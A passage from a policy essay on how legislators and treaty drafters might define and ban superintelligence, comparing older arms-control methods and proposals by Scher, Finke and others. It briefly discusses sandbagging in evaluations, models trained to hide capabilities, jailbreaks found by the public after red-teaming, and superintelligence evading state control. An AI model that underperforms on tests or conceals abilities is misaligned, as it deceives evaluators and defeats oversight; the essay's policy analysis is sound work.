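Outsiders see less of the evidence. Anthropic could redact anything non-public from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed most of what the evaluators found most informative, explaining that the details could help other developers. Surveying employees does not make up for the missing evidence. In May, reviewing an earlier Anthropic report, METR (2026) found that a staff survey on AI use gave little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of its small sample and the framing of its questions.

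A precursor of this kind is harder to police than plutonium. A model's effect on research depends on the staff who use it, the chips they have and the problems they are stuck on, so the same model might double the pace at one company and barely change it at another. The company also holds most of the evidence. It has a commercial reason to advertise the effect, but if the Act passed, it would have a reason to deny it to avoid prosecution.

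METR's later tests support the narrow reading of "automate". On 20 November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that the abilities that matter for AI research were getting harder to measure as they improved. When the evaluators asked models to design new evaluations, METR's staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models are improving fastest on tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as coding and mathematics. A computer can't check a choice of research direction in the same way, so a test built from checkable tasks could greatly overstate a system's usefulness to a laboratory.

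### Banning self-improvement on its own

Casar posted "Ban RSI" (recursive self-improvement) the day after METR published its assessment of Anthropic. In the interview about his "skinny bill", he said that without better control of the situation "we cannot just allow RSI to go unabated". He thought the idea might win some Republican votes.

A bill limited to self-improvement would leave out the computation limit, the new department and the comparison with human intelligence. It would still have to define which self-improvement it covers. Lorica, writing about the METR assessment, listed what counts as AI-driven self-improvement among the questions that regulators have to answer.

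AI is improving AI in all three of these hypothetical cases. At one company, an engineer asks a model to make a training program run faster. At a second, agents run a hundred experiments overnight and an engineer picks the best in the morning. At a third, agents design, train and test the next model, and an engineer only gives formal approval. Casar presumably wants to stop the third company and leave the first alone, but the second works much as leading laboratories already do.

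A rule could require a person to approve each change to a model's design or training. An inspector could check this against the company's records, but no one could check "greatly accelerate" that way. The third company's engineer did sign the form, though, so the rule would also need some measure of whether the approval meant anything, such as how long the engineer spent on it or how often engineers rejected the agents' proposals. A company could satisfy either measure by slowing its staff down or having them reject a few changes for show.

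The drafters may also have little time. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation put full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, though he allowed that the estimates could be wrong or that bottlenecks could still appear. If the extrapolation is right, a bill introduced when the new Congress meets in January would have only months to become law before the practice it forbids began.

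## Testing the five older methods on superintelligence

Legislators in a hurry tend to copy wording that has already been negotiated. A drafter could adapt each of the five older methods to superintelligence in a sentence or two, but the resulting definitions would depend on assumptions that held well enough for laser weapons, biological weapons and weather modification and may not hold for AI.

### Design purpose

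On the model of the laser protocol, a clause might read:

> No party shall develop or transfer an AI system specifically designed, as one of its functions, to greatly exceed human cognitive performance in nearly all domains.

This works only if outsiders can find out what a developer is trying to build, and if the developer's plans determine what the finished system can do.

A company's aims would be easy to establish at first. Many AI companies say openly that they want to build AI that surpasses people at every mental task, which is as good evidence as the sales leaflet for the Chinese laser disturber. But their lawyers would probably rewrite the mission statements within weeks of the clause becoming law. After that, the best evidence would be in the companies' files, much as the evidence about American dazzlers was in the Pentagon's.

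The assumption about plans is weaker. Engineers who build a laser choose its power and can calculate what the beam will do to an eye. Scher and colleagues point out that an AI model's behaviour emerges from automated training instead of being written by hand, and that no one can confidently predict a new model's abilities before training it. A company might train a model to write software and then discover that it also outdoes specialists in law, chemistry and persuasion. Scher and colleagues cite the laser protocol as a precedent for banning a technology in advance, but they note that its wording does not cover making the weapon by accident. Their draft therefore also forbids activities that "materially advance toward ASI", whatever the developer intended.

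One repair is to add "or that someone can easily modify to exhibit such performance", much as the Sanders-Casar summary did. The clause would then cover the software model and a model whose developer had trained it to hide what it could do. "Easily" would need a limit, such as a maximum amount of further training. The added words would, though, change the test from what the system was designed for to what it can do. The negotiators on autonomous weapons made the same change when they settled on "is capable of".

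Scher and colleagues offer a different solution. Under their draft, the parties assume that any unauthorized training above the agreed limits is aimed at creating superintelligence. This spares governments an argument about motive that nobody could settle. The assumption would not work in an American criminal court, where prosecutors have to prove intent, so a national law would have to make the unauthorized training run itself the offence. Under both this solution and the previous one, the designer's actual purpose would matter little.

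### Permitted purpose

Suppose a drafter borrows from the Biological Weapons Convention instead:

> No party shall train or keep AI systems of a type or on a scale that has no justification for medical, scientific, commercial or other peaceful purposes.

Almost every AI company has a peaceful purpose and could comply with this without changing anything. The original criterion is useful because someone with an innocent reason to hold anthrax needs very little of it. That is why the size of Iraq's growth-medium imports exposed its weapons programme. An innocent AI developer wants as much computation as a guilty one, since a more capable model is a better product. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) listed this among the differences from nuclear technology. A reactor and a bomb are separate things, whereas a more powerful AI is directly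 a more dangerous one.

The criterion also assumes that harm comes from people who intend it. If a company lost control of a superintelligent system that it had built to cure cancer, its good intentions would not protect anyone. Mirror bacteria raised the same problem, because they could cause harm even if they were made for a peaceful purpose.

A defender of the method could reply that it never relied on the list of peaceful purposes alone. It also puts the burden of justification on the holder, and it applies that burden to type and quantity. A drafter could keep both features and raise the standard:

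> A developer must show that no narrower or smaller system would serve the stated purpose. General ability is not a purpose in itself.

A hospital could justify a model that only reads chest X-rays, but the clause's last sentence would prevent a company from justifying an assistant able to do any office job. The case is harder if a drug company truthfully shows that a very general system finds better medicines than any narrow one. The clause would then allow the kind of system it was meant to stop, so the drafter would also need a ceiling that applies regardless of purpose.

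Somebody would also have to judge the justifications. The Biological Weapons Convention leaves this to each party, and the Soviet Union judged itself compliant. In Scher and colleagues' draft, a medium-sized training run can start only after American and Chinese inspectors at the site have both approved it in writing, and it may use only techniques on an approved list. A technical body could make exceptions for self-driving cars, medical technology or safety tests, even above the general ceiling. The draft therefore uses peaceful purposes to grant exceptions to a numerical ban, whereas the convention uses them to define the ban. The draft's approach is better for AI, because a mistaken exception affects one project, while a loose definition affects everyone.

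### Size of effect

ENMOD's threshold applies only once the harm has happened, which is tolerable because a country could survive most of the harms its drafters had in mind. A ban on superintelligence cannot wait for a first violation, so the clause has to refer to capacity:

> No party shall develop or operate an AI system capable of causing widespread, long-lasting or severe harm to the people of any state.

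ENMOD's threshold is much too low to define superintelligence. An understanding to the treaty defines "severe" as including serious disruption of an economy, which a model that is good at hacking might already be able to cause. Raising the threshold to the death of millions or the permanent loss of human control would exclude existing products, but evaluators could not test for it directly. They would have to infer whether a model could end civilization from smaller tests, such as whether it breaks into a protected network.

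The smaller tests are unreliable. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, describes a team that paid people to try to make its system produce harmful answers. In about 3,000 hours, none of them succeeded on all ten test cases, but when the team opened the system to the public, several people did so within five days. Scher and colleagues add that someone may later discover a new way of prompting an old model that makes it perform much better. The nuclear security specialist Dumbacher (2025), in *The Path of Most Resistance*, warns that testers of advanced models will also face "sandbagging", in which a model performs below its real ability. A model that passes a test may therefore still have the ability the testers were looking for.

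Evaluators also need a finished or at least half-trained system, and by the time a system is finished, the developer has already built what the clause forbids. Scher and colleagues say they would prefer to limit abilities directly, and that they limit computation only because nobody can forecast abilities.

The method is still useful as a check during training. Their draft lets the technical body ask for copies of a partly trained model and order a pause if it sees worrying abilities. ENMOD's negotiators listed effects that always count, whatever their measured size, and an AI treaty could list abilities in the same way. Finke suggests listing the ability to copy itself without help, to carry out cyberattacks at a stated level, or to do a large share of today's mental work. Such limits would track the danger more closely than limits on computation would, but Finke concedes that nobody has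 yet specified levels of ability that would withstand a determined effort to get around them.

### Feasibility trigger

A trigger would let governments put the whole problem off:

> The parties undertake to agree on rules for superintelligence when its development is about to become feasible.

This assumes that somebody can foresee feasibility early enough to negotiate. The recent record is poor. In October, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters, who have the best record of predicting world events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd, who was more bullish than most, had expected models to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of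 2026. They reached 94% by September.

An example from mathematics shows how this would affect a trigger. In December 2024, a survey asked more than 1,000 AI researchers when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a $1 million prize. Their median answer was about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Suppose a treaty had required governments to meet once the median expert expected this within ten years. Based on the survey, governments would have expected to meet in about 2044.

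Todd's scorecard is one writer's assessment over a short period, and some of the forecasts were too fast. Events have moved at 70% to 90% of the speed in *AI 2027*, an aggressive scenario published in 2025. Most forecasters were also right that AI would not yet have had large effects on economic output or employment, which suggests that abilities can advance well ahead of economic disruption. A trigger tied to job losses, which outsiders can at least observe, might therefore be met even later.

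Forecasting may be about to improve. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on traditional questions, such as who will win an election. Conditional questions, which ask what would happen if something else happened first, are one of the remaining challenges. Governments deciding whether to act would need to know the answer to such a question, namely how soon superintelligence would arrive if they did nothing. They might also hesitate to let an AI system advise them on whether to restrict AI.

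Even a good forecast would have to leave time for negotiations. The law of the sea treaty took nine years, and diplomats needed twelve to describe autonomous weapons. In his talk, Scher compared waiting to driving towards a cliff edge in fog. Since the driver can't see how close the edge is, Scher thinks he should brake now. In their paper, Scher and his colleagues also give practical reasons for acting early. Once someone has trained a dangerous model, governments have to control everyone who runs it as well as everyone who trains a new one. With each year of delay, more AI chips also spread to more owners, and perhaps to secret state facilities.

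### Conditions for lifting a ban

The Statement on Superintelligence reverses the trigger. As the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* explains, the ban should come first and stay until scientists broadly agree that developers can build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. A treaty version might read:

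> The prohibition applies from the day this agreement enters into force. It ends only when the parties decide, on the published advice of a scientific panel, that developers have met the conditions in the annex.

A ban that applied by default would not depend on anyone noticing superintelligence approaching. If the forecasters were wrong, the ban would start too early or last too long. The Antarctic mining ban also applies by default.

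The Statement's two conditions for lifting a ban suit a petition better than a treaty, because the Statement does not specify which scientists must agree or how to measure public support. A treaty's annex would have to settle both questions. Mowshowitz, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, cites the organizers' polling, in which 64% agreed with the call and 5% supported the status quo. That poll measured support for starting a ban. Measuring support for ending one would require a different question, and the answer might differ by country.

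Scher and colleagues give a longer list of conditions. They suggest waiting until alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, has a years-long record of solving problems. They would also want agreement that its methods work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a single, globally monitored project to build the system. It may be impossible to show conclusively that the methods work on superintelligence. Scher and colleagues expect the hardest alignment problems to appear only at advanced levels of ability, which the ban would prevent anyone from reaching. Researchers would have to infer from weaker systems that their methods will work on stronger ones, and sceptics could always dispute that inference.

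Finke's paper is the most detailed account of how such an agreement might end. It assumes that the NATO countries and China have agreed to limit training computation and would raise the limit in steps. Finke reviewed eight sets of earlier agreements, including the Biological Weapons Convention and the ABM Treaty, and found none with criteria for ending the agreement once it had achieved its aim. They mainly set out how a dissatisfied state can leave. Finke then graded possible conditions for relaxing a limit by their accuracy (how well each tracks the real danger) and their verifiability (how easily everyone can tell whether it has been met).

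| Condition for relaxing the limit | Accuracy | Verifiability | A difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed period runs out | Low | High | Companies can spend the period preparing to restart |
| AI causes no serious incidents | Medium | High | Good behaviour by limited systems says little about stronger ones, and someone could stage an incident |
| Governments create a joint AI project | Medium | High | It would need perhaps unprecedented cooperation and could become very powerful |
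| Safety research and public preparedness make enough progress | High | Medium | Experts do not agree on how much is enough |

No condition scores high on both, so Finke recommends postponing the choice. Restrictions would start at once and last five years, during which a new organization would propose the conditions for relaxing them. If the parties could not agree on its proposals, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

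Finke is not suspicious enough of that default. An extension needs agreement, so a government that wants to resume development could block both the conditions and the extension and let the limit lapse. The 1899 ban on bombing from balloons also had a five-year term, and it expired just as aircraft were becoming useful. Finke reasonably argues that governments are more likely to sign, and less likely to cheat, if they have a way out. A treaty could provide one by letting individual states withdraw while the limit continues for everyone else.

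The two proposals differ on withdrawal. Finke would let a state withdraw on four months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its interests, because builders have put up a leading data centre in about that time, and the signatories would need to respond if an outsider started one. If no outsider could catch up, Finke would omit the withdrawal clause. Scher and colleagues require 12 months' notice. A departing state would also have to give up its large clusters of AI chips or let inspectors disable them, and it could still face sabotage or even military strikes if it tried to build superintelligence. Their terms better fit the danger they describe, but a great power seems unlikely to accept them.

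### A catch-all clause

The 1948 definition of weapons of mass destruction covers future weapons comparable to the atomic bomb. The equivalent for AI would be:

> This prohibition also covers any system developed in future, by whatever method, whose abilities are comparable to those of a superintelligence.

The word "comparable" worked in 1948 because people knew what an atomic bomb had done to Hiroshima, but nobody has seen a superintelligence to compare a new system with. Comparing the system with people instead brings back the questions of which people and which tasks. A drafter could name an existing model as the benchmark and ban anything that beats it by a stated margin on a set of secret tests. Evaluators could run that comparison, but the ban would hold AI at roughly its present level. Scher and colleagues want that, but Casar presumably does not, since he has stressed that his bill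 would not pause all AI systems.

Catch-all wording is more promising for covering the methods of building superintelligence than for defining superintelligence itself. The current method is large-scale training on specialized chips. Scher and colleagues warn that an agreement covering only machine learning might encourage researchers to invent another kind of AI outside its scope, perhaps one modelled more closely on the brain. Their draft therefore forbids developing superintelligence "by any means", and its technical body could extend the research limits to any other approach that seemed likely to produce it.

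The drawback is that their definition of AI may, as they say, be too broad, since it might include spellcheckers. That matters less than it would in a criminal statute, because the definition of AI does not decide what the draft prohibits. The ABM Treaty's statement on future systems did not mention testing, so a catch-all for AI should specify separately whether it applies to research, training, testing and use.

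### What better wording would not change

Scher's talk also named differences from earlier arms control that have nothing to do with drafting, including the amount of money at stake. Advocates often cite the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phased out the chemicals damaging the ozone layer. Scher compared the market for those chemicals, around $10 billion, with the $4 trillion value of Nvidia, the chip company. This exaggerates the gap because it compares the size of a market with one company's stock market value. Todd's figures allow a fairer comparison. By July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning revenue at a rate of $100 billion a year, about ten times the size of the chemicals market, and both were growing quickly. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, companies could keep selling their existing systems, which would reduce the loss but not remove it.

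AI also differs from nuclear weapons in that private companies are developing it. Governments own nearly all nuclear weapons and can give orders to the people who look after them. A government that signed a ban on superintelligence would have to police some of its most valuable firms, which could lobby against the ban or look for a country outside it, as The Metals Company did with seabed mining.

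A finished model is also easy to copy. Inspectors who watch a state burn a stock of anthrax can at least see that stock disappear, but a company that deletes a model cannot prove that no copy exists. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models in mid-2025 that had used more training computation than their draft would allow. Developers had released many of them openly, so the draft does not try to stop people from using them and only limits their further training.

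The sceptics have a strong general case on verification. Dumbacher argues that arms control has relied on tests, quantities or uses that others can see, and that artificial general intelligence is unlikely to offer them. It would be an information technology, and states have a weak record of controlling those. Several rounds of expert talks at the United Nations have produced non-binding norms on cyberwarfare but no treaty, and automation has no international controls.

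AI at its present scale depends on physical facilities that inspectors could watch. A large data centre uses as much electricity as a town, and Scher estimated in 2025 that about three factories made the main processors for nearly all AI chips. Dumbacher's argument applies much better to the ideas behind AI, which researchers can work on almost anywhere.

Finally, AI improves by degrees. A country has either tested a nuclear bomb or not, but no single event separates a very good model from a superintelligent one, so any line will look arbitrary to the company just above it. Scher and colleagues point out that governments have accepted arbitrary lines before, including limits below what they already had. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, for example, made the leading naval powers scrap dozens of large warships. But Finke notes that several parties broke the treaty in spirit or outright,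 and that Japan eventually gave notice to leave.

Superintelligence may differ from nuclear weapons in a way that would favour a ban. A nuclear weapon gives its owner an advantage, but Scher argues that a superintelligence nobody can control would kill its makers along with everyone else, so it is worthless as a weapon. Low military value was the condition that best matched the bans that held. However, governments would have to be convinced that superintelligence is uncontrollable, which treaty wording cannot settle, and companies are telling them that it will be enormously useful.

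### Banning the system or regulating the harm

Other writers would leave superintelligence undefined and write rules for what AI systems do. Simon Chesterman, a law professor in Singapore, grants that a pre-emptive ban has moral clarity, and that the world has drawn red lines around human cloning and germ weapons. But in *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), he doubts that prohibition alone would halt the technology, because developers might move underground or offshore, and he does not think the law can easily define when a machine is too much like a human mind. For the near term he recommends making code traceable, imposing strict duties of oversight on the people behind a system, and requiring them to set aside money for any harm it causes. He also describes proposals to license high-risk systems and create an international oversight body. Dumbacher expects norms and regulation instead of treaties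 like those on nuclear weapons, though this is more a prediction than a recommendation.

Rules of this kind are easier to draft because a legislature can describe a fraud, a power cut or a death without saying how intelligent the responsible machine was. They also answer the objection Reason raised against the Sanders-Casar bill, that a ban punishes people for what a system might do.

Chesterman himself states the limit of rules on harms. Licences, liability and sanctions all assume that the state can compel obedience, but a true superintelligence might evade the state's control. Compensation is also useless if nobody is left to claim it. These rules therefore suit systems that people can control, and they may well be enough if superintelligence is distant or turns out to be manageable.

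Scher and colleagues think neither is likely enough to rely on. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of responding AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction if AI came to outperform people at every task. A 10% risk, they argue, is far more than governments accept from nuclear power stations. They admit that their plan would forgo useful technology, give up the American lead and create powers that an authoritarian government could abuse. To the last objection, they answer that without a ban, one to ten people might control superintelligence. That assumes somebody could control it, which is hard to reconcile with their main argument, though it would be bad whether a few people controlled it or nobody did.

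The two camps disagree mostly about the future and less about law. Someone who expects decades of controllable systems has good reason to prefer rules on harms, but those rules offer little to someone who expects an uncontrollable system within a few years.

### The combination that survives best

For those who want a ban, the older methods work better together than alone. The reversed trigger should come first, so that the prohibition applies from the start and continues unless the parties agree to lift it. The everyday rule would be a limit on training computation, because inspectors can check it. The permitted-purpose method would allow exceptions if the developer could show that a narrower system would not serve the purpose. Tests during training would be a second check, and a catch-all clause would extend the ban to new methods. The definition would leave out design purpose, though a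 prosecutor might still use a developer's plans as evidence of recklessness.

Scher and colleagues propose something close to this, with a firmer default than Finke's. Their plan for updating the numbers has a flaw, though. The head of the technical body could tighten a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both the United States and China accepted it. The government whose companies were closest to the old limit would have the most reason to refuse.

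The weakest point is research, because better algorithms weaken any limit on computation. Scher and colleagues estimate that algorithms have historically improved by a factor of three a year. At that rate, in a little over four years, about a week of training on a cluster too small to be monitored could match a training run at the level their draft prohibits today.

They think inspectors could enforce their draft's ban on such research because few people have the skills, perhaps 5,000 at the leading companies, and governments could interview them and encourage them to report violations. But an algorithm can begin as a page of notes, and Scher called verification of the research ban one of the plan's weak points. In the United States, the ban would also raise a constitutional question about free speech. Since 1946, American law has treated certain nuclear information as secret from the moment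 anyone thinks of it, even a private citizen. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case. The Supreme Court has never decided whether such a rule is compatible with free speech.
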